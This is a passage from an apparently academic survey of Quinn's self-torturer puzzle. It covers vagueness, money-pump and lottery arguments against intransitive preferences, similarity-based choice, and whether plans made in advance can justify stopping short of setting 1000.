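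Elson explains this with a distinction between two kinds of desire. A binary desire is either satisfied or not. Someone who wants to go to Churchill, Manitoba, to see the polar bears gets what he wants if he goes and doesn't if he stays home. An essentially comparative desire is a desire for more of something, or less of it, with no point at which the person has had enough. Someone who simply prefers seeing larger mammals would rather see an elephant than a polar bear, and a polar bear than a Scottish wildcat. Asking whether he has satisfied this desire makes sense only if we say what we are comparing the outcome with.

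The shepherd's desire for a cairn is binary, even though "cairn" is vague. The desire gives him no reason to act once he can no longer satisfy it. The self-torturer's desire for less pain is comparative, so it still gives him a reason to refuse the next turn, no matter how many he has taken.

This distinction raises a problem for Tenenbaum and Raffman's description of the man. They credit him with the project of living a relatively pain-free life. If that were his only concern about pain, he would have no reason to refuse more of it once his life was clearly no longer relatively pain-free. Chappell suggests that they could add projects with higher thresholds, such as avoiding a life with excessive pain, but he thinks thresholds are the wrong place to look. Suppose a life stops being clearly "relatively pain-free" after 19 increases and is clearly not so after 25. It would be absurd to mind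 the six increases from 19 to 25 more than the first 19 just because they take a life from clearly fitting an English phrase to clearly not fitting it.

Chappell extends this to most supposedly vague aims. Elson treats the wish for a restful night's sleep as all-or-nothing, with a vague boundary between restful and not. Chappell thinks the wish is shorthand for wanting more restful sleep, in which case a lost minute can matter. The only convincing exception he can think of is a whimsical one, in which a child on a first flight might really want to be inside a cloud, and it could be vague whether the plane was ever fully inside one.

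Chappell is persuasive about pain, but Elson's diagnosis can hold even if the man's desires for less pain and for more money are both definite. It requires only that the rate at which he would exchange pain for money be unclear.

### Why the last step still looks good

Asgeirsson (2019), in *The Influence of the Sorites Paradox in Practical Philosophy*, argues that the self-torturer's reasoning is not a sorites. In the heap argument, the tolerance principle is a separate premise that people accept only because it sounds right, so they are free to reject it. But in Quinn's story, we can check each step without such a principle by comparing two neighbouring settings. The man can't feel any difference in pain between them, and he gets another $10,000 for moving to the higher one. The principle that every turn is worth taking only summarises these comparisons, so nobody can reject it without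 changing the story.

To support this, Asgeirsson uses a logic developed by the philosopher Elia Zardini, in which a chain of individually valid inferences need not be valid as a whole. In this logic, a claim that someone accepts only because he inferred it from another claim cannot support a further inference. This blocks the heap argument. We can see that the large piles are heaps, but this becomes less clear as the piles shrink, until our only reason for calling a pile a heap is that the one before it was. We then cannot infer that the next pile is a heap. The self-torturer's argument is not blocked, because he has a direct reason for every turn, including the last.

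Asgeirsson seems to assume too much when he says that the story guarantees that each turn maximises expected utility. On the orthodox view, at least one turn must lower the man's utility, because he would rather be at 0 than at 1000. The story can specify his preference in each comparison, but it cannot also guarantee that these preferences fit together as orthodox theory requires.

Still, he has found a real difference between the two cases. Nobody who looks at five grains is tempted to call them a heap. But when people consider settings 999 and 1000 on their own, many still think the man should take the money. On Elson's account, this turn is far beyond the borderline range and clearly a bad one. Vagueness can explain why the man hesitates near the best setting, but not why a clearly bad trade still looks good.

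Elson's curves obscure this difficulty. By the sixteenth turn, the pain outweighs the payment almost five to one, and such an offer would tempt nobody. Curves that bent more gently over all 1,000 settings could make each bad turn only slightly bad, which would be closer to Quinn's story. But then Elson would also need to explain why people fail to notice that these turns are bad.

Elson acknowledges that his argument assumes tolerance principles are false. He thinks this is overwhelmingly plausible, but some philosophers dispute it. Michael Dummett, for example, concluded that some vague words for what we observe are incoherent. Elson replies that such doubts would not help Tenenbaum and Raffman show that vague projects are free of the sorites paradox.

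The more serious limit is that Elson's account applies only to a dial on which each turn hurts slightly but noticeably more, and he admits that this version of the puzzle is substantially weaker than Quinn's. If a turn really made the man feel no worse, Elson cannot see what could justify refusing $10,000, since pain is bad only because of how it feels. He does not claim to have solved Quinn's version, and he does not think anybody else has either.

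## Is the mistake in the agent's preferences?

Elson argues that at least one of the self-torturer's trades is bad. If so, at least one of his preferences between neighbouring settings is mistaken, and he ought to revise it. Orthodox theorists who give him this advice still have to show what is wrong with circular preferences, and how someone with ordinary feelings about pain and money came to have them.

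### Paying to return to the start

The best-known argument against cyclic preferences is the money pump, a series of trades in which someone ends up paying for a thing he could have kept for free. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, imagines a man in 1955 who has an offer of a full professorship at $5,000 (contract A). He prefers an assistant professorship at $6,000 (contract C) because it pays much more, so he pays the dean $20 to swap contracts. He prefers an associate professorship at $5,500 (contract B) to C because it carries more prestige for slightly less money, so he pays another $20. For the same reason he prefers A to B, and he pays a third $20. He now has his original contract and is $60 poorer, and the dean can repeat the same trades.

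Another of Gustafsson's examples is closer to Quinn's. A coffee drinker cannot taste the difference between one lump of sugar and two, or between two and three, and when she tastes no difference she prefers less sugar. But she can tell one lump from three, and she prefers three because she has a sweet tooth. Her preferences form a circle too, and an exploiter could charge her for a series of swaps that leaves her with the coffee she started with.

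Quinn's dial turns only one way, so the self-torturer can't go through the full cycle of his preferences unless a technician offers to turn the device off at setting 1000. He would give up his earnings and pay a small fee for that, leaving him poorer than when he started.

The usual reply is that a sensible person would see the dean's plan. Suppose the professor knows all three offers in advance. He can work out that he would accept the last one, so taking B would mean paying to get A back. He prefers C to that, so he pays once, for contract C, and refuses the second trade. Reasoning this way, from the last choice back to the first, is called backward induction.

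An agent with foresight can avoid this pump, but other pumps work even against her. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz (2020), in *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*, point out that the first of these relied on the doubtful assumption that the victim would keep trusting her own future rationality even at points she could reach only by acting irrationally. They describe a simpler pump that doesn't need this assumption, because every choice that backward induction recommends ends the series.

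*Money-Pump Arguments* calls a scheme of this kind the Upfront Money Pump. In the professor's case, the dean would start by offering to let him pay $20 and keep A, with no more offers. If he refuses, the dean offers him B. If he refuses that too, the dean offers him C, and if he turns down all three offers he keeps A for free. The professor reasons as follows:

1. At the last offer he would take C, since he prefers it to A.
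2. At the second offer he would therefore be choosing between B and C, and would take B.
3. At the first offer he is therefore choosing between B and A minus $20. He prefers A to B by more than $20, so he pays.

The agent has paid for a contract that he could have kept by saying no three times. If adding a penny to each option wouldn't change his preferences, Gustafsson can extend the scheme until the agent pays more than $1,000,000.

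One objection is that the professor's first choice was sensible, since he knew he would not go on refusing. Gustafsson agrees, but says the argument is aimed at the professor's preferences, which are why he cannot count on himself to refuse. Another objection is that paying for A when he could have had it for free is a worse outcome than just having A and $20 less, and if he minds this enough, he will refuse to pay. Gustafsson replies that if we may distinguish outcomes as finely as we like, we can make any series of choices look rational. He would distinguish two outcomes only if it is rational to care about the difference between them. The argument also depends on the assumption that a rational choice depends only on what the agent can still bring about. Someone who sticks to a plan because he made it earlier would reject this.

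Foresight would also keep the self-torturer away from 1000. Suppose that refusing a turn ends the offers for good, and that he prefers the higher of two settings if they are fewer than 400 notches apart and the lower one otherwise. From any setting between 601 and 999, he would carry on to 1000. At 600 he would stop, because he prefers 600 to 1000. From any setting between 201 and 599, he would carry on to 600, so at 200 he would stop to avoid ending up at 600. He therefore turns the dial 200 times and collects $2 million. But if the manufacturer had added another hundred settings at the top, the same reasoning would take him to 300. Settings he will never reach should not affect how much pain he accepts, so even when he avoids disaster, his preferences are a poor guide to where he should stop.

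### Paying to relabel lottery tickets

In *A Risky Challenge for Intransitive Preferences*, Timothy Luke Williamson (not the Timothy Williamson who defends sharp boundaries for vague words) offers a challenge that uses a fair lottery and needs neither an exploiter nor a series of trades. We can illustrate it with the professor's contracts and three tickets, each equally likely to win.

| Winning ticket | First lottery | Relabelled lottery |
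|---|---|---|
| 1 | B | A |
| 2 | C | B |
| 3 | A | C |

The professor prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, so he prefers the result of the relabelled lottery whichever ticket wins. Under a principle called statewise dominance, he should therefore prefer the relabelled lottery and be willing to pay something for it. But each lottery gives him a one-in-three chance of each contract, and only the numbers on the tickets have changed. Williamson concludes that defenders of intransitive preferences must give up those preferences, give up statewise dominance, or accept that a person can be required to pay to relabel the tickets of a fair lottery.

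The self-torturer has the same problem. Imagine a lottery with 1,001 tickets, one for each setting at which he might stop. If we raise the result on each ticket by one setting, except that 1000 becomes 0, he will prefer the new result on every ticket. Yet his chance of ending up at each setting is unchanged.

This challenge seems stronger than the money pump, because foresight and planning do not help when there is only one choice to make. But he cannot learn from it which of his preferences to change. Rubinstein and Segal (2012) note that someone with a cycle over three options will be "frozen" when he has to choose from all three, since whichever he picks, he prefers another. They suggest that this may lead him to reconsider his preferences and remove the cycle. To do that, he needs to know where the cycle came from.

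### Ignoring small differences

The psychologist Amos Tversky and the economist Ariel Rubinstein proposed that people often simplify a choice by ignoring any respect in which the options are close. Voorhoeve and Binmore use this idea, called similarity-based choice, to explain the self-torturer's preferences. In Rubinstein's version, a person compares two options in three stages:

1. If one option is better in every respect, she chooses it.
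2. If the options are similar in one respect but not in the other, she ignores the first and decides by the second.
3. If neither stage settles the matter, she uses some other rule.

Voorhoeve and Binmore use an example about three job applicants to show how this can produce a cycle. Suppose the employer counts two scores as similar if they differ by no more than 10 points, and at the third stage chooses the more intelligent applicant.

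| Applicant | Intelligence | Experience |
|---|---|---|
| x | 20 | 60 |
| y | 30 | 40 |
| z | 40 | 20 |

The employer treats x and y as equally intelligent, because they are only 10 points apart, and prefers x for his experience. She prefers y to z for the same reason. But x and z differ by 20 points in intelligence and 40 in experience, so she cannot ignore either difference. She applies her third rule and prefers z to x. The two differences in intelligence that she ignored add up to one large enough to determine her preference.

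In 1996 the Swedish philosopher Erik Carlson described a version of Quinn's puzzle in which a turn may hurt slightly but noticeably more, and this version fits the pattern. When the man compares neighbouring settings, he treats the pain as similar and the money as different, so he takes the money. When he compares 0 with 1000, he treats both as different, and he decides by the pain.

Unlike Elson's comparison with the heap, this explains why even the last turn looks attractive. Settings 999 and 1000 are as close in pain as 0 and 1, so the man ignores the difference there too, however bad the trade is. Voorhoeve and Binmore note, however, that at setting 990 he already has $9.9 million, so another $10,000 may also seem a small difference. Raising the payments at the higher settings would restore the effect.

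The evidence that people's choices form cycles is disputed. Voorhoeve and Binmore report that Tversky systematically produced cycles by offering people a series of options in which neighbouring options differed little in the most important respect and a good deal in another. But Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011) re-examined Tversky's data and more than twenty other studies of humans and animals, and argued that they contain no unambiguous evidence of intransitive preferences. In *A Tailor-Made Test of Intransitive Choice*, Baillon, Bleichrodt and Cillo (2015) measured each subject's preferences and designed choices for that person that should have revealed cycles if the similarity models were right, but they found only a few.

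These results make it less likely that similarity-based choice explains much everyday behaviour. They are weaker evidence against Voorhoeve and Binmore's diagnosis of the puzzle, which concerns an unusual series of a thousand choices, each with a tiny difference in pain and a conspicuous payment. Nobody has tested how people would behave over nineteen years on Quinn's device. The diagnosis needs only to explain why readers find each trade so attractive when they imagine it.

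### How the self-torturer could revise his preferences

Voorhoeve and Binmore think that ignoring small differences can be rational. It saves effort, because the man can compare pain with pain and money with money without asking whether $10,000 is worth the extra discomfort. This does no harm in most situations, but on Quinn's dial that is the one question that matters, and he skips it a thousand times in a row.

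They suggest that he answer it by comparing every setting with a distant one, such as 0. For each setting, he asks how much money he would need at 0 to be as content as he would be at that setting with the money it earns him. In their example, he would need $60,000 at 0 to be as content as at setting 11, where he has $110,000 and a little discomfort. Setting 749 comes with $7,490,000, but the pain is so bad that he would pay up to $50,000 to stay at 0 instead. Setting 11 is therefore better than setting 749, and the best setting is the one for which he would need the most money.

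He should make sure that each setting he considers is far from the one before, because if he works through the dial in order, he may start ignoring small differences again. Settings near 0 are too similar to 0 for this method, so he should compare those with a higher setting.

Any method that gives each setting a number will produce a transitive ranking, so transitivity is no evidence that this ranking is right. Voorhoeve and Binmore therefore recommend checking it. The man can compare 11 and 749 directly, or repeat the exercise from 1000. If moving from 1000 to 11 would be worth as much to him as another $2 million, and moving to 749 only as much as another $500,000, then 11 again ranks higher. When two methods disagree, he has to decide which judgement he trusts more and revise the other.

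This advice is useful for finding a reasonable range, but less convincing as a way to choose between 300 and 301, since few people could say whether they would need $412,000 or $413,000 to make up for a life of mild pain. And however carefully the man assigns his numbers, he must end up preferring to refuse the money at some setting. Voorhoeve and Binmore say that people who were told their choices were intransitive usually felt they had made a mistake. But they admit that these people might still feel drawn to the same choices if offered them again.

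### Must one of a hundred trades be bad?

Chappell thinks the self-torturer should refuse some of the trades even when he considers them one at a time. *Irrational Increments for the Self-Torturer* argues that if a hundred turns, each adding the same pain for the same payment, together do more harm than good, then the average turn also does more harm than good.

If the first few turns are worth taking, later ones must be worse than average, and the hundredth is certainly a bad trade. This assumes that the trades never improve as the dial goes up. If they could improve, we would know only that at least one of the hundred was bad.

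Chappell calls it incoherent to reject a hundred turns as a package but accept the hundredth after taking the other ninety-nine. Tenenbaum and Raffman's principle of Non-Segmentation allows this if the hundredth turn is offered on its own. They could reply that Chappell has assumed what he needs to prove, because his argument works only if the harms of the separate turns add up to the harm of the whole package. Some philosophers deny that value must work this way. Muñoz (2022), in *Sources of transitivity*, argues that transitivity can fail when an option has several dimensions of value that do not combine by addition. Baumann (2022), in *Rational Intransitive Preferences*, argues that rationality requires transitivity only in some cases, because the utility of a difference need not be linear.

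A made-up rule shows how the harm of many steps together could exceed the sum of their separate harms. When the man compares two settings d notches apart, he counts the extra money as d points in favour of the higher one and the extra pain as d²/100 points against it. A single notch adds 1 point for money and 0.01 points for pain, so he accepts it. Two hundred notches together add 200 points for money and 400 points for pain, so he refuses them. If he counted the pain of those notches one at a time, it would total only 2 points.

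A person could follow this rule without contradicting himself, so averaging alone does not refute Non-Segmentation. But the rule is strange for someone who cares about how much he hurts. Life at setting 200 will feel the same whether he got there in one jump or in two hundred small steps, yet under the rule the pain counts as two hundred times worse if he jumped. Chappell's insistence that "pain is pain" is persuasive here. If what matters is the pain the man will feel, its badness should not depend on how many steps he took to reach it.

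The case for Non-Segmentation then rests mostly on examples such as Barry's injection. Similarity-based choice can explain why it seems obvious that he may accept the offer: his two levels of pain are so close that we ignore the difference and look only at the money. He may still be right to take the injection, if $100,000 matters more to him than the extra pain. But our confidence that he would be right at every level of pain is less trustworthy, because we would feel it even if some trades were bad.

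### When every cigarette carries the same risk

Tenenbaum and Raffman think that orthodox theorists cannot deal in this way with a smoker who gets the same pleasure from every cigarette and runs the same small, independent risk each time. If the damage from smoking built up instead, she could find a point at which the next cigarette was no longer worth it, much as the self-torturer can on Elson's account. There is no such point when the risks are independent.

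If each cigarette has a probability p of causing a mutation, the chance of at least one mutation after n cigarettes is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. The table shows this chance for someone who smokes twenty cigarettes a day, when p is 1 in 100,000.

| Time | Cigarettes | Chance of at least one mutation |
|---|---|---|
| One cigarette | 1 | 0.001% |
| 50 days | 1,000 | 1.0% |
| 1 year | 7,300 | 7.0% |
| 10 years | 73,000 | 51.8% |
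| 30 years | 219,000 | 88.8% |

Suppose that each cigarette gives the smoker 1 unit of pleasure and that a mutation would do her 80,000 units of harm. The expected harm of a cigarette is 80,000 ÷ 100,000 = 0.8 units, so it is worth smoking, and so is the next one. If a mutation would do her 300,000 units of harm, the expected harm is 3 units, and even the first cigarette is a mistake. She should not smoke a few and then quit in either case.

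She might already have a mutation without knowing it, and then another cigarette can't do her any more harm of this kind. Later cigarettes are therefore slightly less risky than the first, but that is not a reason to stop after a few. So orthodox theory still allows her only to smoke every time or never.

Tenenbaum and Raffman argue that the orthodox view has the same implication in other parts of life. On that view, a parent can coherently skip the child's car seat on a short trip only if she would skip it on every similar trip, and so expose the child to an unacceptable risk. A driver can coherently go slightly over the speed limit to get to a meeting on time only if he would always speed in similar circumstances. They find these implications as hard to believe as the one about smoking.

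Orthodox theorists can reply that real occasions are seldom so similar, and that their theory permits moderation whenever some occasions are more valuable than others. A cigarette at a friend's wedding may be worth more to the smoker than one on an ordinary day. If the expected harm of each cigarette is 3 units, she should smoke only those worth more than 3 to her, which might be one or two a year. Likewise, a parent may have good reason to skip the car seat when rushing an injured child to hospital, but not when driving to the supermarket.

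If the cigarettes are all alike, orthodox theorists have to accept the all-or-nothing verdict, though it is less strange than it sounds. Suppose the smoker quits after five cigarettes to protect her health. Refusing the sixth spares her a risk of 1 in 100,000, which she thought too small to matter when she smoked the fifth. Quitting also spares her the risk of all the later cigarettes, but it means giving up their pleasures too, and she faced almost the same future before she lit the first one. So if quitting is the better choice now, she would have done better never to start.

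Her mistake may not look like one because it is so small. Each cigarette gives her 1 unit of pleasure and 3 units of expected harm, so the five together give her an expected net loss of 10 units. That is trivial next to the 300,000 units at stake if she develops a mutation, and it would be natural to think that someone who stops so early has done nothing wrong.

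## Does a plan made in advance solve the puzzle?

Telling the self-torturer to revise his preferences may not help. As Portmore points out, he may be unable to change them, and in any case Quinn wanted to know how someone with these preferences should act. Quinn's answer is that the man should decide at the start where to stop, and stop there even though he would still prefer to go one notch further.

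### Three ways to get through a series of choices

Suppose the man prefers the higher of two settings if they are fewer than 300 notches apart, and the lower one otherwise. Each notch earns him $10,000, and the offers end permanently the first time he refuses a turn. How far he goes depends on how he makes his choices.

He might choose step by step, comparing only his present setting with the next. The next setting is only one notch higher, so he always prefers it, and he ends up at 1000 with $10 million. Once there, he would rather be at any setting from 0 to 700.

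He might instead use backward induction, predicting his later choices from the top of the dial down. At every setting from 999 down to 701, he would go on to 1000, because it is fewer than 300 notches away. At 700 he would stop, because going on would take him to 1000, exactly 300 notches higher. He can now treat 700 as the end of the dial and repeat the reasoning below it.

| Where he is | Where going on would take him | What he does |
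|---|---|---|
| 701 to 999 | 1000 | goes on |
| 700 | 1000 | stops |
| 401 to 699 | 700 | goes on |
| 400 | 700 | stops |
| 101 to 399 | 400 | goes on |
| 100 | 400 | stops |
| 0 to 99 | 100 | goes on |

Since he starts at 0, he turns the dial 100 times and stops with $1 million.

The self-torturer could also consider all the dial's settings before he starts, adopt the best plan he can find, and keep to it. Edward McClennen called this resolute choice in *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990), and David Gauthier defended a similar view. A resolute man who has planned to stop at 250 stops there, although he prefers 251 to 250.

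Some philosophers see nothing wrong with the step-by-step method. Duncan MacIntosh, whose view Tenenbaum and Raffman discuss, thinks someone with intransitive preferences can choose rationally between any two options by taking the one he prefers. He may end up with something he would gladly trade for what he had at the start, but that is a consequence of his preferences. Fullhart (2024), in *Embracing self-defeat in normative theory*, argues more generally that we should not reject a theory just because following it leads to avoidable results that are bad by the theory's own standards. Fullhart may be right about theories in general, but the self-torturer regards 1000 as clearly unacceptable and has all the willpower he needs to avoid it, so he has good reason to look for another method.

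Portmore shows that simply combining the first two methods leads to a contradiction if the man is always rational and knows it. From 0 he could turn the dial once and stop at 1, which he prefers to 0, so he ought to turn it. The same argument applies at every later setting, and since he always does what he ought, he will go to 1000. But he prefers staying at 0 to reaching 1000, so he ought not to make the first turn. The contradiction arises because the argument for turning the dial depends on what he could do next, while the argument against it depends on what he would do.

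Portmore thinks both arguments compare the wrong things. He accepts that the next setting is always better, but denies that anyone can be required to do something he could do only by responding badly to his reasons. Someone might know only that people who take a daily multivitamin tend to live longer. The belief that the vitamins cause this might be true, and holding it might do her good, but she could reach it only by mistaking a correlation for a cause, so it is not a belief she ought to form. Portmore argues that some turns of the dial are like this. But it is hard to say which ones without already having some idea of where the man should stop.

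Backward reasoning avoids the contradiction more simply, because the man predicts his choices with the same method he uses to make them. In the example, he expects the first turn to lead to 100, not 1000, and he makes it because he prefers 100 to 0.

### How the length of the dial changes the answer

But backward reasoning makes the man's stopping point depend on where the dial ends. Here is what he would do on dials of different lengths, with his preferences, the payments and the pain at each setting unchanged.

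| Top setting | Where he stops | What he earns |
|---|---|---|
| 899 | 299 | $2,990,000 |
| 900 | 0 | nothing |
| 1000 | 100 | $1,000,000 |
| 1100 | 200 | $2,000,000 |
| 1199 | 299 | $2,990,000 |
| 1200 | 0 | nothing |

On the dial that ends at 900, the settings above 0 where he would stop are 300, 600 and 900. If he turned the dial at all, he would go on to 300. He prefers 0 to 300, so he never starts. If the dial had ended one setting earlier, he would have made almost $3 million.

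Yet setting 900 does not make any lower setting more painful or less well paid. If 299 is a good place to stop on one dial, it should be a good place to stop on the other.

A defender of the method could point out that the top of the dial is relevant because it affects what the man will do later. On the longer dial he would carry on from 1 to 300, and if he cannot prevent this, he is right not to start. But he would carry on only because he would use the same method at every later setting. A man who could rely on himself to stop at 299 would have no reason to turn the money down.

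Some of the predictions are also questionable. He stops at 100 because he expects that he would otherwise go on to 400 and stop there. But he could reach 400 only by turning the dial at 100, which is a mistake by the same reasoning. If he had ignored that reasoning at 100, it is unclear why he should expect to follow it at 400. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz raised this kind of doubt about the first money pump for agents with foresight, and it applies equally here.

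Foresight can even make things worse. Rabinowicz (2001), in *A centipede for intransitive preferrers*, describes a series of choices in which someone with intransitive preferences defeats himself by reasoning backwards. An earlier paper, *Money Pump with Foresight*, considers resolute choice as an alternative. Resolute choice would help the professor who paid the dean $20 to keep his own contract because he predicted that he would accept a later offer. If he had planned to refuse all three offers and then refused them, he would have kept his contract for free.

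### The highest setting worth reaching

A resolute self-torturer still has to choose a plan, but there is no setting that he prefers to all the others.

Erik Carlson, who described the version of the puzzle with noticeable steps, proposed a rule for this situation, which White explains and provisionally adopts. If the man has a definite attitude to every pair of settings, he should plan to stop at the highest setting that he prefers to every lower one. In the example this is 299. He prefers it to every lower setting because they are all fewer than 300 notches away. Setting 300 fails because it is 300 notches above 0, and every higher setting fails for the same reason. If he were exactly indifferent between the rule's pick and some higher setting, he could plan to stop at either.

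The rule picks setting 299 on every dial in the table, however many settings lie above it. It also agrees with orthodox decision theory whenever the man's preferences are transitive and one setting is best. The best setting passes the test because he prefers it to every lower one, and any higher setting fails because he does not prefer it to the best. In Elson's model of the dial, the rule picks setting 10, which has the highest net value.

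It is less clear why comparisons with lower settings should count for more than comparisons with higher ones. The rule rejects 300 because the man prefers 0 to it, but he also prefers 300 to 299, and the rule gives that preference no weight. White argues in its defence that the man is deciding at the start whether to plan on moving up to a given setting, and that planning to go past a setting he clearly prefers to his destination would make no sense.

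That is a good reason not to plan on 300, since he would rather refuse the device altogether. It does not fully explain why 299 is acceptable, because stopping there also means giving up something he prefers. Perhaps the best defence is that every plan has this defect, and a plan to stop at 299 at least never leaves him wishing he had stopped earlier. But it takes him to the limit of what he would accept. Other people might think stopping at 150 is better, but by his own preferences it is not.

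### When his preferences are unclear

Nobody's preferences switch at exactly 300 notches. Quinn said the self-torturer has no discoverable first setting that he likes less than 0, so a man who tries to apply Carlson's rule directly will find many comparisons he cannot settle. He might be unable to tell which setting he prefers, or there might be no fact about which he prefers. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some philosophers think two options can be incommensurable, meaning that neither is better and they are not equally good. A life with a little more pain and a lot more money may be incommensurable with the life he has now. If so, adding another $100 to one of them would not make it better than the other, though it should if the two were equally good.

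Quinn's solution begins with a filtered series, a selection of settings far enough apart for the man to have clear preferences among them. If he considers only 0, 50, 100 and so on up to 1000, each move takes 50 weeks and earns him $500,000, and he can feel the difference in pain. In White's illustration, he prefers 300 to every lower setting in the series, but 350 is definitely worse than one of those lower settings. So he plans to stop at 300.

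This resembles Voorhoeve and Binmore's advice to compare settings that are far apart, but they wanted the man to use these comparisons to correct his other preferences. On Quinn's view, he can make a sensible plan while still preferring 301 to 300.

The result may depend on how far apart the selected settings are, so Carlson added a way to choose the spacing. The man should use the finest series in which he finds a definite reversal, meaning a setting he clearly prefers to all earlier ones in the series, followed by a setting that is clearly worse than one of them. He then plans to stop at the last setting before the reversal.

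Suppose the self-torturer clearly prefers the higher of two settings when they are fewer than 280 notches apart and the lower when they are more than 320 apart, and cannot decide in between. With a spacing of 40, he clearly prefers 240 to 0 but cannot compare 280 or 320 with 0, so he finds no clean reversal. Wider spacings also fail until he reaches 46, which gives a series that includes 276 and 322 but nothing between them. He clearly prefers 276 to every earlier setting in the series, and he clearly prefers 0 to 322. Under Carlson's method, he should therefore stop at 276.

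However, the man could find the finest series only if he knew that his uncertainty begins at exactly 280, and Quinn thought he could not discover this. In practice he would have to choose a spacing that was obviously wide enough. With a spacing of 90, he would compare 270 with 360 and stop at 270. He would get $60,000 less than at 276, which he prefers to 270, but he would still clearly prefer 270 to 0.

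White notes that Carlson set out to say where the self-torturer should plan to stop, but left open why he should keep to the plan once he gets there.

### Why stop when the next setting looks better?

Quinn answers, in words that White quotes, that the man is still bound by "a reasonable strategy that correctly anticipated all facts", including facts about his preferences. The principle lets him change his plan when he learns something new, such as that the pain at 200 is much worse than the trials suggested, or that doctors have discovered a drug that blocks it. But when he planned to stop at 300, he took into account that he would prefer 301 once he got there, so feeling that preference gives him no new reason to go on.

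The plan gives the man something to consider besides the next notch and the next $10,000. At most settings, his decision looks the same as it did the week before. But at 300, he can also consider that he intended to stop there.

Quinn's principle departs from the usual view of instrumental rationality, on which a past decision has no authority of its own. On that view, if the self-torturer can still reach a setting he prefers, he should move to it. Quinn accepted that an earlier decision can sometimes override a present preference. Real people might seldom be able to use his principle, because their plans rarely anticipate everything. But the self-torturer knows all the relevant facts, so the principle applies to him.

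The principle has a much stranger result in Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle of 1983. A billionaire offers someone $1 million if, at midnight, she intends to drink a toxin the following afternoon. The toxin would make her ill for a day but do no lasting harm. She will receive the money in the morning, and she doesn't have to drink the toxin to keep it. By the afternoon, drinking it would make her ill and gain her nothing.

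Suppose that she somehow managed to form the intention. Her strategy was reasonable, because $1 million is worth a day's illness, and she adopted it foreseeing everything that would happen later, including her wish not to drink. Quinn's principle therefore seems to imply that she must now drink the toxin. Gauthier accepted this conclusion, because a person who can carry out such plans does better than one who cannot. But it is hard to see why it would be irrational not to drink once she has the money.

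### Bratman's appeal to regret

The American philosopher Michael Bratman gave plans a more limited authority in the essay *Toxin, Temptation, and the Stability of Intention*. As Tenenbaum and Raffman state his condition, it is rational to keep to a plan against one's present preference if one reasonably expects to regret abandoning it and does not expect to regret keeping it. The woman in the toxin puzzle would not regret leaving the glass alone, so the condition does not make it rational for her to drink. But someone who planned to go to bed after one episode of a series, and knows she will be sorry tomorrow if she watches another, has a reason to turn the television off.

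Bratman thought the self-torturer was in the second position. If the man goes past his planned stopping point, Bratman argued, he will "follow the slippery slope all the way down" to the last setting. His original decision was his best chance of avoiding that, and if he breaks it, he has little reason to think he would keep a later one. So when he reaches the stopping point, he can expect to regret going on, and he should stop.

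Tenenbaum and Raffman agree that the self-torturer should stop at his planned setting if he would otherwise end up at 1000, but they see no reason for a rational person to believe that he would. Some settings above the planned one are acceptable and the last one plainly isn't, so a rational self-torturer can expect to stop somewhere in between. Some people may be unable to stop anywhere except at a point they chose in advance. That would be a fact about their psychology, and Quinn stipulated that the self-torturer does not lack willpower.

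The man with the 300-notch preferences shows how much depends on this prediction. Suppose he planned to stop at 299 and is wondering whether to go on. If he would afterwards choose step by step, he would reach 1000. He prefers 299 to 1000, so he would regret breaking the plan, as Bratman says. But if he would afterwards reason backwards, he would stop at 400. He prefers 400 to 299 because it is only 101 notches higher, so he would not regret going on.

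In the second case, Bratman's condition no longer requires the man to keep to his plan, but he still should not go past 299. He prefers 299 to 0 and 0 to 400, so breaking the plan would take him from a setting that is better than refusing the device to one that is worse. He might well regret having agreed to wear the device, but he would not regret the turn that took him past 299.

### Stopping one notch late

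Tenenbaum and Raffman also describe a self-torturer who breaks her plan and comes to no harm. She plans to stop at 25, but when she gets there she decides to go one step further, and stops at 26. She cannot feel any difference between 25 and 26, she has an extra payment, and she prefers 26 to both 25 and 0. If plans are binding, she seems to have acted irrationally, yet it is hard to say what she did wrong.

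Tenenbaum and Raffman reject the objection that she was lucky to stop at 26 and could not have relied on doing so. They argue that she knows what every setting is like and fully controls the dial, so where she stops is up to her.

Tenenbaum and Raffman also reject a better answer, which is that her reason for passing 25 was just as good a reason for passing 26. On this view, if preferring the next setting was enough to override her plan, it should have been enough to keep her going all the way up. They object that this assumes whatever justifies one turn must justify all of them. They believe she may be permitted to stop at many different settings without being required to stop at any particular one.

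White, who also thinks the appeal to plans fails, does not regard this example as a refutation. It only shows what someone who believes in binding plans has to explain. Quinn could say that the woman reopened a question she had already settled with full information. This criticism is real but mild, since it would apply equally to someone who planned to have the soup, ordered the salad instead and enjoyed it. It does not seem to be the same kind of criticism we would make of a person who ends up in agony at 1000.

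The example is also more convincing for some plans than for others. If the man with the 300-notch preferences planned to stop at 200 and went on to 201, he would still prefer his setting to every lower one. If he planned to stop at 299 and went on to 300, he would like his setting less than setting 0, where he started. We could then explain without mentioning his plan why he should have stopped, by comparing 300 with 0.

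People often stop in time without having made a plan. Tenenbaum and Raffman give the example of someone who takes a break from an important memo to browse the web. One more second of browsing will never prevent her from finishing the memo, though enough seconds together will. She goes back to work while there is still enough time, usually without having chosen a second in advance or picked one at random, and nobody would call her irrational for not planning when to stop.

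### The man who never made a plan

White's main objection to Quinn and Bratman is the case of a self-torturer who vaguely expects to stop in time, never decides where, and ends up at setting 1000. Neither Quinn's principle nor Bratman's condition can explain his mistake, because both are about when a person may abandon an intention, and he never intended to stop at any particular setting.

The obvious reply is that the self-torturer's mistake was failing to make a plan. He knew what lay ahead and that the weekly choices would all look alike, and a plan would have protected him. He had another chance to make one every week but never did.

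To test this reply, White imagines a second man who makes no plan and has the same vague confidence that he will stop in time. He turns the dial for a few years, decides that he has enough money, and stops at a comfortable setting. If failing to plan were the main fault, both men would be guilty of it. The second man may deserve some criticism for being careless, although White finds it hard to say exactly what the criticism would be. But even without a plan, he has clearly avoided the irrationality of the man who went on to 1000.

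White grants that plans are still useful. A self-torturer who doubts that he will stop in time would be wise to choose a setting at the start and resolve not to go past it. But if going on to 1000 is irrational even for someone who never made such a resolution, the resolution cannot be what makes it irrational. White suggests that the man should be guided by the comparison of settings that a good plan would have been based on, and he can make that comparison whether or not he adopts the plan.

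## Can a series of choices be irrational when no choice in it is?

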